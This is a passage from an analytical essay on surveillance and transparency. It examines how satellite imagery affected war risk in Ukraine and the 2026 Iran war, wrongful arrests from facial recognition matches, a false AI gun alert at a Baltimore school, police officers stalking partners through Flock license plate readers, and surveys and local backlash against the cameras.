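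Suppose two states, A and B, dispute territory worth 100. If A would win a war with probability p, and war would cost the two sides c_A and c_B, then war is worth 100p − c_A to A and 100(1 − p) − c_B to B. Both sides prefer a deal if A's share, x, satisfies

100p − c_A ≤ x ≤ 100p + c_B

With p = 0.6 and costs of 10 each, both sides prefer any share for A between 50 and 70 to war. But A may privately believe that it has an 80 percent chance of winning, while B puts A's chance at only 40 percent. A will then refuse anything below 70, B will offer no more than 50, and they may fight. If satellite images bring the two estimates to 65 and 55 percent, A will accept 55 or more and B will offer up to 65, so a deal is possible again. In general, a peaceful deal exists as long as the gap between the two estimates, multiplied by the value of what they are fighting over, is less than the combined cost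 of the war.

The two governments can't solve the problem just by talking, because each has a reason to mislead the other. A state may get a better deal by exaggerating its strength, and revealing its plans helps the enemy prepare. Pictures from a third party are harder to falsify than a minister's claims, so Marshall has a good point in this part of the theory.

Satellites can photograph tanks and airfields, but they can't show whether soldiers are willing to fight or how much loss a government will accept. Fearon also identified a cause of war that better information can't remove. Suppose everyone can see that A's chance of winning will soon rise from 60 to 90 percent. A will then be able to demand at least 80, leaving B with at most 20, while fighting now is worth 30 to B. Unless A can make a believable promise not to use its future strength, B may attack first even though it knows all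 the facts. In such a case, clear pictures of a rival's new missile sites could even make war start sooner.

### Satellites and disputes between states

The best direct evidence comes from *Spying from Space*, a study by the political scientists Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke (2021). They compared which countries had launched reconnaissance satellites with militarized disputes between states, ranging from threats of force to war. In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organization, they say their data cover 1950 to 2010 and that the spread of these satellites appears to have made the world more peaceful.

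Unlike Marshall, they emphasize surprise more than mistaken guesses about strength. An attacker who catches the defender unprepared is more likely to win, but satellites make surprise harder because they can reveal an army gathering before it invades. In Fearon's model, losing surprise lowers p, the attacker's chance of winning, so a government may decide that invading is no longer worthwhile.

The study is observational, and countries with their own reconnaissance satellites tend to be rich. Several also have nuclear weapons, which give their enemies another reason not to attack. The satellites in the data belonged to governments, which mostly kept the pictures secret. Planet launched its first satellites in 2013, too late for Early and Gartzke to test what happens when newspapers can buy daily images of most of the Earth.

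The Cold War gives their argument some historical support. Muszyński-Sulima (2023) argues in *Cold War in Space* that military satellites gave the United States and the Soviet Union unprecedented amounts of information about each other and ended the early Cold War's shortage of intelligence. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the two governments promised not to interfere with each other's means of checking compliance, which included satellites. Schneier's objection did not apply to this transparency because each side could see the other and retaliate, which is partly why it worked.

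Public images are another possible restraint, because voters can use them to check what their own leaders say. *Private Eyes in the Sky* reports survey experiments that tested how people respond when commercial satellite images accompany a government's claims. The images shifted public opinion, strengthening or weakening the effect of the official statement depending on what they showed. A president who invents a threat therefore takes a larger risk if a private company can photograph the place. The same pictures will also be useful to a government that wants a war and has a real threat to point to.

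### Ukraine in 2022

Marshall's own example is the Russian invasion of Ukraine. He told Diamandis that Putin had expected to mass his troops unnoticed, and that Planet's pictures "put that to bed." Even if Putin expected this at first, he can't have for long, because American newspapers were reporting on the build-up by early November 2021 and soon published satellite photographs of it. That month, the director of the CIA flew to Moscow to warn the Russian government about what the United States had seen. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, after more than three months of news coverage.

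Putin may have wanted the army to be seen. In December, Russia demanded that NATO stop expanding and withdraw forces from Eastern Europe, and a visible army made the demand more threatening. In Fearon's model, a state can get a better deal by showing its real strength, so exposure can help an aggressor who is bargaining.

The images showed how many troops there were but not what Russia planned to do with them. Ukraine's president publicly played down the danger of a full invasion in January 2022, and several European governments doubted that it would happen, although they had all seen the pictures. The Kremlin's worst mistake seems to have been expecting Kyiv to fall within days. It apparently underestimated how hard Ukrainians would fight and how much help they would get, which no camera could show.

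A few weeks before the invasion, Gartzke and Early applied their findings to the crisis and wrote that exposure "is not always enough to inhibit aggression" but had led a growing share of aggressors to scale down their ambitions or think twice. That claim is more careful than Marshall's story, and the invasion does not refute it. Marshall also says only that transparency makes war less likely, which a single war can't disprove. The wars that satellites have prevented would be much harder to find, because generals seldom announce that they have cancelled a surprise attack. But Ukraine isn't evidence for the claim either, and it is the only case Diamandis offers.

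The pictures did give Ukraine's allies time to send weapons and prepare sanctions, and they undermined Russia's announcement in mid-February that some of its troops were going home. In a later article for 360info, Gartzke and Early wrote that satellites let Ukrainian soldiers see where Russia was preparing to strike and helped the world document crimes that might once have gone unrecorded. When Russia said that the bodies in the streets of Bucha had appeared only after its troops left, satellite images from March showed bodies lying there during the occupation. The images had not prevented the killings, but they made it harder to lie about them, as the video of Floyd's death had done.

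### Withheld images in 2025 and 2026

Marshall assured Diamandis that accountability would be there "for the whole world to see, no matter what." That depends on companies continuing to sell satellite images during a war. In March 2025, the United States paused military support for Ukraine for about a week. As part of the pause, it suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images that it had been paying for and supplying through a government program, although the satellites were still working.

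A much longer interruption began after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. At first, journalists used commercial images as Diamandis would hope. CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) recounts that on 2 March, before the Pentagon had released details of the strike, CNN published a picture of a smoking operations center in Kuwait where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members. In the same period, Planet began delaying its images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones by four days. By 10 March the delay was two weeks and covered the Middle East, as Arana (2026) reported in *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay*. A spokesperson quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war* said no government had required the change and it was "Planet's decision."

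Shakil (2026), in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*, reported on 4 April that the US government had asked all satellite image providers to withhold pictures of the conflict region indefinitely. Planet agreed and applied the policy to images going back to 9 March. It would release pictures only case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest. Its rival Vantor, formerly Maxar, said the government had not contacted it but that it was already limiting access under its own rules.

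SatNews reported in *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) on 5 July that Planet was restoring access. Diamandis published his essay on 25 June, so Marshall's company was still withholding pictures of the largest war in the news when Diamandis quoted him as saying "No one can hide anymore." The essay does not mention the restriction.

The reason for the restrictions was that American officials suspected Iran of using commercial images to choose targets. A reporter can use a picture to see which hangar a missile hit, but the people who fired it may use the same picture to decide whether to fire again. Transparency during a war can therefore help attackers kill more accurately. Shortly before sharp commercial images went on sale, the Carnegie Endowment (1999), an American research institute, expected them to reveal the movements of both troops and refugees. It said that whether this was good or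 bad would depend on who used the images and how.

But the limits extended beyond American bases to Gaza and southern Lebanon, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), which summarizes an opinion article by the analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs. Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) noted that images of those places help to assess harm to civilians. Early in the war, commercial images had helped journalists examine American strikes on civilian sites and had shown more damage to American bases than the Trump administration acknowledged. The government therefore had a reason to want the blackout besides protecting its troops, though this doesn't prove that it acted for that reason.

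American regulators can require licensed companies to stop collecting or selling certain images, a power known as shutter control, but the government did not need to give a legal order. It is also the companies' largest customer, and Militarnyi cites Ballinger's view that its requests carry weight for that reason. Voice of Vienna's *EU* (2026) reported in July that the European Union had also agreed, after an American request, to delay free public images of the Gulf from its Copernicus satellites by 24 hours.

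The blackout did not hide everything. Kelevitch (2026), in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*, describes how *The Washington Post* found damage to at least 228 structures or pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites. Its reporters started with 128 satellite images published by Iranian state-affiliated media and checked 109 of them against Copernicus images. This supports Marshall's view that secrets are getting harder to keep, but the transparency was far from neutral. Iran had no reason to publish images of its failed attacks, and checking the published images could not reveal the ones it left out.

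Kevin O'Connell, who used to run the US Office of Space Commerce, said foreign competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered pictures of the same places after American companies stopped. An enemy government may then keep its access to images while journalists and aid workers lose theirs, which is close to the one-way arrangement Diamandis fears. By late November, Planet had restored only part of its Middle East coverage. By then, the House Intelligence Committee had also asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government. Ballinger and Toombs warn that such a plan could give officials more influence over which images the public sees.

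## Errors and misuse in systems already in use

Ellison called the arrangement he described "unimpeachable". Video is usually a reliable record of what happened in front of the camera, but police and school staff often act on the output of software that analyzes it, for example to identify a face or detect a gun, and that output can be wrong. People with access to the recordings can also search them for private reasons, and the companies that store them can let them leak.

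Most evidence of such failures comes from lawsuits, official reviews and news investigations. It can show that a failure happened and how, but not how often failures happen, because searches and alerts that go well rarely make the news and many failures never become known.

### A face match in Fargo

Police around Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a woman who had used a fake identity card at several banks. An investigator in neighboring West Fargo ran the photo on the card through facial recognition software. According to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), the software returned a social media photo of Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee who says she had never been to North Dakota.

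West Fargo's police gave her name to Fargo's detectives, who wrongly assumed that their colleagues had also run the banks' surveillance pictures through the software, as Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, explained in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). Zibolski pointed out that the person carrying a fake ID may not be the person in its photo. Even a perfect match to the photo would have been poor evidence of who had walked into the bank. West Fargo's police said they lacked enough evidence to charge anyone in their own case.

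A Fargo detective nevertheless asked for a warrant. The county prosecutor's office asserted that there was probable cause and a judge agreed, according to FindLaw, a legal information site. Police arrested Lipps in July 2025 while she was babysitting a neighbor's children. She spent months in a Tennessee jail, partly because of alleged probation violations in an unrelated case and partly, FindLaw reports, because she contested her transfer to North Dakota. Once in North Dakota, she could not pay a $100,000 bond. She was released on Christmas Eve, after more than five months in jail, when bank records showed she had been in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. Her lawsuit says she lost her home and car, and that the woman in the surveillance video had a different build and different tattoos.

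In March 2026, Fargo's police first said they had used the right safeguards. A week later Zibolski apologized for the mistakes, but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. Under his temporary rules, a commander must approve each facial recognition search, and detectives may use only state or federal systems, according to Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026). His interim successor told the television network A&E that the investigation "could have been more complete" but that prosecutors might file the charges again. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reported on 2 December that the city denies all of Lipps's allegations and has asked a federal judge to dismiss her $10 million suit.

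The software was only partly responsible for putting Lipps in jail, because a detective, a prosecutor and a judge could each have stopped the case. But the prosecutor and the judge probably relied on the detective's account and so did not check it independently.

The arrest of Robert Dillon of Fort Myers, Florida, shows another way checks can fail. In August 2024, police accused him of trying to lure a child at a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home. A sheriff's office had run grainy surveillance photos through a system that gave him a 93 percent similarity score, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. A restaurant employee then picked his photo out of a lineup.

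A similarity score measures how alike two pictures look to the software, not the chance that they show the same person. If a program compares a suspect's picture with 10 million photographs and wrongly finds a close match for one innocent person in a million, it will return about ten innocent people, plus the culprit if the collection includes them. The lineup adds less evidence than it seems to, because the software picked Dillon because he looked like the suspect, and a witness could easily pick him for the same reason.

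Other surveillance data favored Dillon. A search of license plate readers found no trace of his car near the restaurant, but the police left this out of their warrant application, according to ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026). The ACLU, a civil liberties group, represents Dillon, so this is one side's account. If it is accurate, more recording would have helped him only if the police had told the judge about the evidence that did not fit their case.

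CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. That is few for a large country, but calculating an error rate requires knowing how many searches police ran. The count leaves out anyone who pleaded guilty to a crime they did not commit, or who never learned that software had suggested their name.

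Many departments already tell officers to treat a face recognition match only as a lead. Florence, Kentucky, had such a policy when one of its detectives arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud in 2024, according to the complaint described in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Prosecutors dropped the case after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. The complaint alleges that the detective did not properly verify the suspect's identity, so such a rule may do little unless a supervisor enforces it.

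### A gun alert at a school

Ellison began his list of uses with schools, where cameras would spot an intruder and alert someone at once. Schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, have used a similar system since 2023. Software from Omnilert checks images from thousands of school cameras for guns. When it finds a possible gun, trained safety staff review the image and either cancel the alert or call the police.

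On the evening of 20 October 2025, a student named Taki Allen was sitting with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice, eating Doritos. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline:

- 7:04 p.m.: the software issues an alert.
- 7:05 to 7:06: three reviewers look at the image and cancel the alert.
- 7:17: the principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct.
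- 7:23: the first officers arrive, expecting an armed person.

Allen said the officers pointed their guns at him, ordered him to the ground and handcuffed him. They found only the chip bag.

The principal had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the picture without noticing the message that canceled it. The state's inspector general for education found that 15 people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department, according to The Baltimore Banner. The people who checked the alert had canceled it within two minutes. The mistake persisted because the system had also sent the unchecked alert to people who did not need it but could act on it.

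The company and the school district said at first that the technology had worked as intended, which was true only in the sense that people were supposed to check its alerts. A company spokesperson blamed the alert on the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image, while the inspector general blamed the position and angle of the student's hand. The district retrained its administrators and accepted the inspector general's recommendations, which included reviewing how many people receive alerts. The inspector general could not confirm that the staff had received the original training because nobody provided attendance records.

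Allen is Black, and his grandfather believes that race played a part. The inspector general found no bias, since the software detects objects and does not consider race. But such software can still make more mistakes with some people than with others, for example if it recognizes dark hands poorly in dim light. One incident can't show whether this happens, so it would take a comparison of many alerts to find out.

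### How many alarms would be real

Baltimore County's staff have received thousands of Omnilert alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1 percent required a call to the police. Guns at school are rare, like uses of force in Rialto, so even a detector that recognizes guns well would produce mostly false alarms.

Suppose police cameras record 1,000,000 encounters a day, of which 100 are violent. Software catches 95 percent of the violent ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It raises 95 real alarms. But 1 percent of the other 999,900 encounters is 9,999, so of 10,094 alarms in all, fewer than one in a hundred is real. In general,

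share of alarms that are real = (d × v) / (d × v + f × (1 − v))

Here v is the share of encounters that are violent, d is the share of violent encounters that the software catches, and f is the share of harmless encounters that it flags. Only f varies in the table.

| Harmless encounters wrongly flagged | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
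| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 95 | about 10 | 90% |

Catching every violent encounter would barely help, because it would add only five real alarms to the 10,094. The software has to flag fewer harmless encounters. About half of the alarms are real when the false-alarm rate roughly equals the rate of violence, here one in 10,000. Developers can lower the false-alarm rate by making the detector stricter, but a stricter detector usually misses more of the violence.

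The same figures also show why the software could be useful. If a person needs two minutes to check each alarm, 10,094 alarms take about 336 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 42 people. If encounters last 11 minutes on average, like the videos in Washington, watching all one million would take nearly 23,000 people the same shift. If the checkers dismiss 99 percent of the false alarms and mistakenly dismiss 5 percent of the real ones, about 90 real alarms and 100 false ones remain, so almost half of the alarms passed to a commander would be real.

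Careful checking works well when a supervisor reviews the previous day's video. It works less well for the live alarm that Ellison described, because it delays the response to a beating. A department would be tempted to send officers before the check is finished, and they could arrive ready for a gunman who isn't there. This happened at Kenwood, although the reviewers had known for 17 minutes that there was no gunman.

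### Police officers who tracked their partners

License plate readers rarely have to detect anything as difficult as violence, so most complaints about them concern the people who use them. Officers can search the database without a warrant.

Michael Steffman was the police chief of Braselton, a small town in Georgia. After he and Marci Bakely broke up in late 2023, he kept texting her about where she had been. She put up cameras, searched her walls for hidden ones and paid a mechanic to look for a tracker on her car. In July 2024 he told her that he had used Flock's cameras, but only once. She later found her plate on Have I Been Flocked, a website that collects the search logs that some police forces release. Steffman had looked up her car and her teenage daughter's about 600 times, often between midnight and 4 a.m. A judge denied her a restraining order for lack of evidence. State agents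 arrested Steffman in November 2025, and he died in April 2026, before trial.

The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026) opens with the case. It found at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of misusing plate readers. In 26 of the cases, investigators said the officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, former partners, those partners' new partners or women they wanted to meet. Flock's system was involved in 46 of the cases.

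Being watched did change how some of these women lived. One, a sheriff's deputy, did not leave her house for a week, and others borrowed relatives' cars. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation described to the Post the same principle Bentham used in designing his prison: an abuser does not have to watch all the time, because the victim only has to believe that he might be watching.

These cases also test Ellison's claim about the police, because Flock's system logs every search. Officers misused it anyway, some of them thousands of times. Their chance of being recorded was close to 100 percent, but the chance that anyone would notice was low. Only a few of the dozens of stalking cases first came to light through internal investigations, according to the Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* (2026). Usually the victim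 had to complain. Once someone noticed, nearly all the officers lost their jobs and faced criminal charges, which suggests that the weak step in the chain from offense to punishment was noticing the offense.

Officer Asad Zahir of Shively, Kentucky, was arrested in August 2026 after Flock's new auditing tool flagged his searches of its camera system. From January into May, he allegedly searched 2,048 times, or about 16 times a day, for two vehicles registered to his child's mother, including 241 times while a court order protected her. Morales reports in *Police officer arrested after tracking ex-girlfriend on Flock camera system* that the tool flagged the pattern on a Monday and Zahir was in custody by Tuesday. Shively's chief called the arrest "what accountability looks like." The case supports Ellison's idea that software can supervise police officers better than busy superiors do, though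 the alert came three months after the last search. The task was also unusually easy, because hundreds of searches for the same car are much easier to detect in a database than an unlawful punch is in a video.

Flock's defenders say such cases are very rare. The company has 140,000 active users, so 46 cases come to about one user in 3,000, but that counts only the officers who were caught. When the police in Albany, Georgia, used the auditing tool, they fired five officers. Albany may be unusual, since departments that found no misuse would not have made the news. The cases also don't show how many other officers were tempted to look up a former partner but held back because they knew about the log.

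Another weakness in Ellison's plan is that the alarm would go to "the sheriff or the chief", who could be the person abusing the system, as the chief was in Braselton. The police chief of Creve Coeur, Illinois, resigned after allegedly using the cameras to follow his ex-wife and telling other officers to track her too. In Jerome County, Idaho, the sheriff searched for his wife's car hundreds of times. He said he was checking that the system worked, and the state's attorney general concluded that a crime could not be proved. In Milwaukee, a detective investigated another officer's misuse of Flock, and prosecutors later charged the detective with misusing it himself.

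### Searches and viewers the public did not know about

Officers can also use a system for official purposes that residents never agreed to. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026), which oversees the police in Berkeley, California, describes an example from a nearby city. A setting that let agencies across the state search the city's license plate readers had been on for 29 of 30 cameras since they were installed, without the city's knowledge. More than 250 agencies ran about 600,000 unauthorized searches over more than a year. Many were probably routine searches that covered a large number of cities at once, so the figure is not a count of abuses. But the city was not enforcing the limits it had promised its residents. The police chief switched off all the cameras and said he no longer had confidence in the camera company.

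In Berkeley, an audit by the police department found that outside agencies had searched its data using the terms "ICE" and "CBP", the initials of two federal immigration agencies. In Illinois, a state audit found that Flock had broken state law by giving US Customs and Border Protection access to data. In *Ensuring Local Compliance*, Flock's chief executive, Langley (2025), admitted that some of the company's public statements about federal agencies had been inaccurate. He said Flock had run limited pilots with Customs and Border Protection and Homeland Security Investigations to help fight human trafficking and other crimes. Officials who buy the cameras may therefore be unable to tell residents who uses them.

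In December 2025, 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves* reported that at least 60 of Flock's Condor cameras were streaming live to the open internet without a password. Condor cameras follow people rather than cars and can zoom in on faces automatically. A reporter stood at a junction in Bakersfield, California, and watched himself on his phone. Other cameras showed children on swings and a woman walking her dog. Anyone who found a camera's address could also download 30 days of video and change the camera's settings, according to SFist (2026).

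Two independent researchers, Benn Jordan and Jon Gaines, worked with the site on the story, according to PetaPixel's *Big Brother Left the Door Open* (2025). The people on camera would have had no way of knowing whether strangers had watched them earlier. The reforms Flock announced in August 2026 included a new way for outsiders to report security flaws.

Flock's own employees caused a dispute in Dunwoody, Georgia. A resident, Jason Hunyar, requested the city's access logs under the public records law and found that the company's sales staff had been opening local cameras. 404 Media's *City Learns Flock Accessed Cameras in Children's Gymnastics Room* reports that these included cameras at a school, a pool and a children's gymnastics room. Flock confirmed that staff had viewed them during sales demonstrations to other police departments but objected to how residents described it. The article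 contains no evidence that the employees had any motive beyond selling software. But parents who accept a camera in a gymnastics room for safety have not agreed to its use in sales demonstrations.

### Who checks the searches

Flock says its customers own the data and decide who can see it. This leaves most of the supervision to about 6,000 communities, many of which have done little. Thirteen states require police departments to audit how officers use plate readers, and at least eight have made misuse a crime, according to the Post. In early August 2026, only about one agency in four had switched on the auditing tool, which was then optional. In Joplin, Missouri, a local group found that officers gave a one-word reason, such as "suspicious", for 85 percent of searches and linked fewer than 3 percent to a criminal case.

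Langley told Forbes in 2025 that he did not think it was Flock's job "to police the police." On 13 August 2026, nine days after the Post's article, the company took a step toward doing so. Flock will require all police customers to use the auditing tool by the end of the year. The system will lock out a user whose searches look abnormal until an administrator reviews them. Officers will have to enter a case number for each search except in emergencies, which the system will flag for later review, according to WKBW's *Flock rolls out new police auditing and accountability controls following surveillance concerns*. Flock will also keep data for less time by default, although WSB-TV reports that existing customers may keep their current limits.

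The lockout is the most promising change, since it could stop an officer like Zahir after a few dozen searches instead of 2,048. The case number should help too, because a supervisor can check it against the department's records. The older requirement to give a reason did not work well. Officers found that the system accepted even "hehehe", as Marlow, a lawyer at the ACLU, points out. Flock then replaced the text box with a menu of acceptable reasons, but a dishonest officer can still choose a false one. Zahir recorded his searches as a drug investigation. Marlow also objects that nobody outside the company has tested how much misuse the auditing tool catches. A department could easily do this by planting fake abusive searches among real ones and counting how many the tool finds.

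The administrator who reviews a lockout may be the chief who ran the searches, so outsiders have to do some of the checking. Bakely discovered the extent of Steffman's searches in a public log, and reporters who noticed odd patterns in published logs exposed officers in Florida and Indiana. This is Diamandis's two-way transparency on a small scale, and it seems to work. However, a log that shows which plates the police have looked up could also warn a suspect. Publishing it after a delay would reduce that risk, but it would also delay any help for victims.

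The public has less control over police video. State laws differ on whether journalists and oversight groups can obtain body-camera footage, as 404 Media noted in its article on Ellison. Ellison promised a judge's control only over the parts that officers had marked as private. He did not say who could search the rest, whether anyone would log and audit those searches, or how someone who appeared in a video could get a copy.

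## Surveys, local decisions and court rulings

Ellison did not discuss whether citizens would agree to constant recording. In a democracy they can refuse through elections, city councils and courts, even if the cameras would improve their behavior. In 2026 many Americans turned against cameras that read license plates, after news reports that police officers had used them to stalk women.

### Whether people would trade privacy for less crime

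The poll question closest to Ellison's bargain is in YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026), a survey of 1,003 adult US citizens in mid-June, a week before Diamandis published his essay. YouGov asked whether they would "sacrifice more personal privacy if it resulted in less crime and terrorism." Thirty-four percent said they would, 38 percent said they wouldn't and 28 percent were not sure. With a margin of error of 4 points, that is close to a tie. YouGov also asked people to assume that the surveillance would work, which no city buying cameras can be sure of.

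The same people sounded much more hostile when the question left room for doubt. Only 20 percent thought that collecting and analyzing Americans' phone and internet data was justified as a way to combat terrorism and crime, while 59 percent called it an "unnecessary intrusion". Some people would apparently give up some privacy for safety but don't believe that surveillance makes them safer.

Nine percent of Americans said it was always acceptable for the government to use facial recognition to monitor citizens in public. Another 52 percent accepted it only when the person was under investigation for a crime, and 26 percent said it was never acceptable. Ellison's plan to record and report everything would therefore be acceptable to about 9 percent. But most people don't reject the technology outright. When YouGov asked about banning police from using it, 43 percent were in favor and 35 percent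 against.

Diamandis advised living so that "being seen costs you nothing", but few people think they do. Asked what would happen if all their personal information online became public, 44 percent said it would be really bad or would ruin their lives, and only 6 percent expected no effect.

Cameras that watch the police are far more popular. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2017, 93 percent of the public and 66 percent of police officers favored body cameras. Those figures are old, and the question was about cameras that record encounters, not software that reviews all the footage.

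### How the wording changes the answer

In 2025, most people in a YouGov survey supported automated license plate readers. A year later, YouGov surveyed 20,000 people for The Washington Post and found more opponents than supporters, according to Slashdot's *As Backlash Grows, More Americans Now Oppose Automated Police License Plate Readers*.

Three other surveys from 2026 differ widely. The National Policing Institute's *What the Public Thinks About License Plate Readers* covers 1,435 adults. *What the Flock?* covers 1,000 registered voters and comes from Navigator Research, a polling project that advises progressives. *Public aid or public worry?*, from 98.3 FM The Word, reports a survey of 1,000 adults by Hanwha Vision America, which sells cameras.

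| Survey of plate readers | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov for The Washington Post | 38% | 46% |
| National Policing Institute | 35% | 54% |
| Navigator Research | about 30% | about 53% |
| Hanwha Vision America | 78% | not reported |

The camera seller's result looks like an outlier, but nearly half of the supporters in its survey wanted strict rules and oversight as a condition. Many such people probably count as opponents when the only choices are support and opposition. The National Policing Institute's survey suggests this. Although 54 percent opposed automated license plate readers (ALPRs) in their community, only a third wanted police to end existing programs, according to Police1's *6 in 10 favor keeping existing police ALPR programs despite broader opposition*. Of the rest, 45 percent of all respondents would keep the programs with new restrictions, and 16 percent would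 keep them as they are. Those two groups total 61 percent, but only 46 percent of respondents supported the readers or were undecided, so at least one in seven opposed the readers and still preferred to keep them.

Naming a purpose changes people's answers even more. In the same survey, 88 percent accepted the use of plate readers to find missing or abducted children, and more than 80 percent accepted it for violent crimes and stolen cars, but only 18 percent did for monitoring protests. Arguments had much less influence. When the institute gave people accurate but one-sided information, their preferences moved by 4.4 points in one direction or 3 in the other. Navigator Research used much stronger language when it asked whether fighting crime should require "putting everyone under constant surveillance and collecting information on millions of innocent Americans", but the 55 percent who said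 it should not were only slightly more than had opposed the cameras in the plainer question.

The survey result most favorable to Ellison is about AI itself. In a Harris Poll of 2,089 adults, 60 percent said that AI security cameras should be used in public "to detect suspicious behaviors before they occur", and only 12 percent said that AI should never be used there. LiveView Technologies, which sells such systems, paid for the poll, according to KSL's *Americans support targeted AI surveillance, oppose 'indiscriminate' monitoring*. The word "suspicious" makes it easy for respondents to imagine the cameras detecting someone else. In the same poll, 63 percent worried that facial recognition could track them at a protest, town hall meeting or political rally. About three quarters also wanted an "on/off" switch for AI surveillance, according to the headline of Security Sales & Integration's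 *Three-Quarters of Americans Want ‘On/Off’ Switch for AI Surveillance* (2026). Ellison's design does not give police officers such a switch.

Opinions differ more by age than by sex or race. The National Policing Institute found that 68 percent of people aged 25 to 34 opposed plate readers, compared with 41 percent of those 65 and over. Party matters less than it does for most subjects. Navigator Research found that 70 percent of independents, 66 percent of Democrats and 55 percent of Republicans were concerned about Flock's cameras. Republicans who identify with Trump's MAGA movement were the only political group in which supporters outnumbered opponents, by 46 to 40 percent. The exception is immigration, where very liberal and conservative respondents in the institute's survey were 72 points apart on whether plate data might reach Immigration and Customs Enforcement. People with more confidence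 in the police are more supportive of the cameras, but 32 percent of those who rated their local department most highly for fairness and respect still opposed them.

The institute and YouGov both surveyed people who had volunteered to take surveys, then weighted the answers to resemble the population. This method makes differences of a few points unreliable, but it can't explain the 70-point gap between finding children and monitoring protests.

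### Vandalism, protest and avoidance

Anderson (2026) reported on 21 August, in *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras*, that NPR had found local news stories of vandalism against Flock's cameras in at least 36 states. People had stolen the cameras, sawed through their poles, driven cars into them, painted over them and shot at them.

Some people responded to cameras meant to discourage crime by illegally destroying them, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that being watched improves behavior. Frey's theory of crowding out predicts something similar, since people who take monitoring as a sign of distrust may cooperate less. But NPR counted states, not incidents or offenders, and a few dozen people could account for many of the broken cameras. Nobody has compared the damage with the car thefts that the same cameras may have prevented.

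Most of the resistance was legal. In Crystal, Minnesota, Brady O'Rourke regularly uses a roof rake, a long pole for clearing snow, to hold a sign in front of the camera near his house. He got the idea from a Florida man who used a pool skimmer. More than 25,000 people registered for a week of protests and teaching sessions organized by DeFlock, a group that maps the cameras. Jay Stanley of the ACLU told Anderson that he had seen nothing like it in more than 20 years as a privacy advocate.

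Others avoid the cameras. Pacific Legal Foundation's *A can of spray paint is not an argument* describes FlockHopper, a tool that plans routes around them. In the National Policing Institute's survey, 11.6 percent of respondents, or about 166 people, said that in the past year concern about plate readers had affected where they drove or whether they went somewhere. The published summary does not separate people who gave up a visit to a clinic or a meeting, which would be a chilling effect, from those who took another street, which would be a minor nuisance.

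### Cities that ended their programs and cities that kept them

By August, at least 100 cities had switched off their plate readers or canceled contracts with Flock or similar companies, according to DeFlock. In *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, law professor Tokson (2026) gave a lower figure of more than 80 in November. *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (Michigan Public, 2026) reported that residents' main worry early in the year was President Trump's crackdown on immigrants. The stalking cases became another concern in the summer.

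State law forced some of the decisions. After Washington's governor signed a privacy law restricting plate readers, Spokane County deactivated nearly 100 cameras in April, and Pierce County, Renton, Redmond and Lynnwood followed. Legislators in at least 16 states introduced bills to regulate the technology this year, but only three states passed one.

Ending a contract with Flock can be difficult. When Elgin Community College in Illinois tried to cancel its contract, Flock refused. The college tied garbage bags over the cameras, and Flock's technicians cut the bags off, Reason (2026) reported. Some cities have also covered their cameras, according to a summary in FeedBagel's *Legal Victory Forces Cities to Consider Releasing Flock Surveillance Camera Recordings*.

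A hundred cities is less than 2 percent of the roughly 6,000 communities that use Flock. Most have kept their cameras, and some places are adding more. In late 2026 the cameras were still spreading across North Carolina, according to a headline collected by the Institute for Justice (2026), and in Glenrock, Wyoming, they had caused little controversy. Police generally want to keep them because they help find stolen cars, missing people and suspects. Dallas police count them among their main tools against crime, according to Officer.com's *Poll*. CLOSUP's *Assessment of investment in license plate readers*, a survey of Michigan local governments, found that 83 percent of those whose police used plate readers considered them a worthwhile investment. However, those officials had chosen to buy the readers and would have been embarrassed to call them a waste. President Trump also said of the cameras,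 "I like them," according to TechRadar's *Trump backs Flock license plate cameras*.

Garrett Langley, Flock's chief executive, changed his tone during the year. The company had earlier said that it and the police were "under coordinated attack" (TheBlaze, *License plate readers or surveillance?*). In August he apologized for the misuse and told Fox News that "what we have to prioritize as a country is compromise" between privacy and safety. Flock also cut its default storage period from 30 days to seven (Landymore, 2026, *Embattled Flock CEO Begs for "Compromise" As Backlash Spills Over*). Langley told NPR that people who dislike the cameras should complain to their city council, and that vandals were committing a felony.

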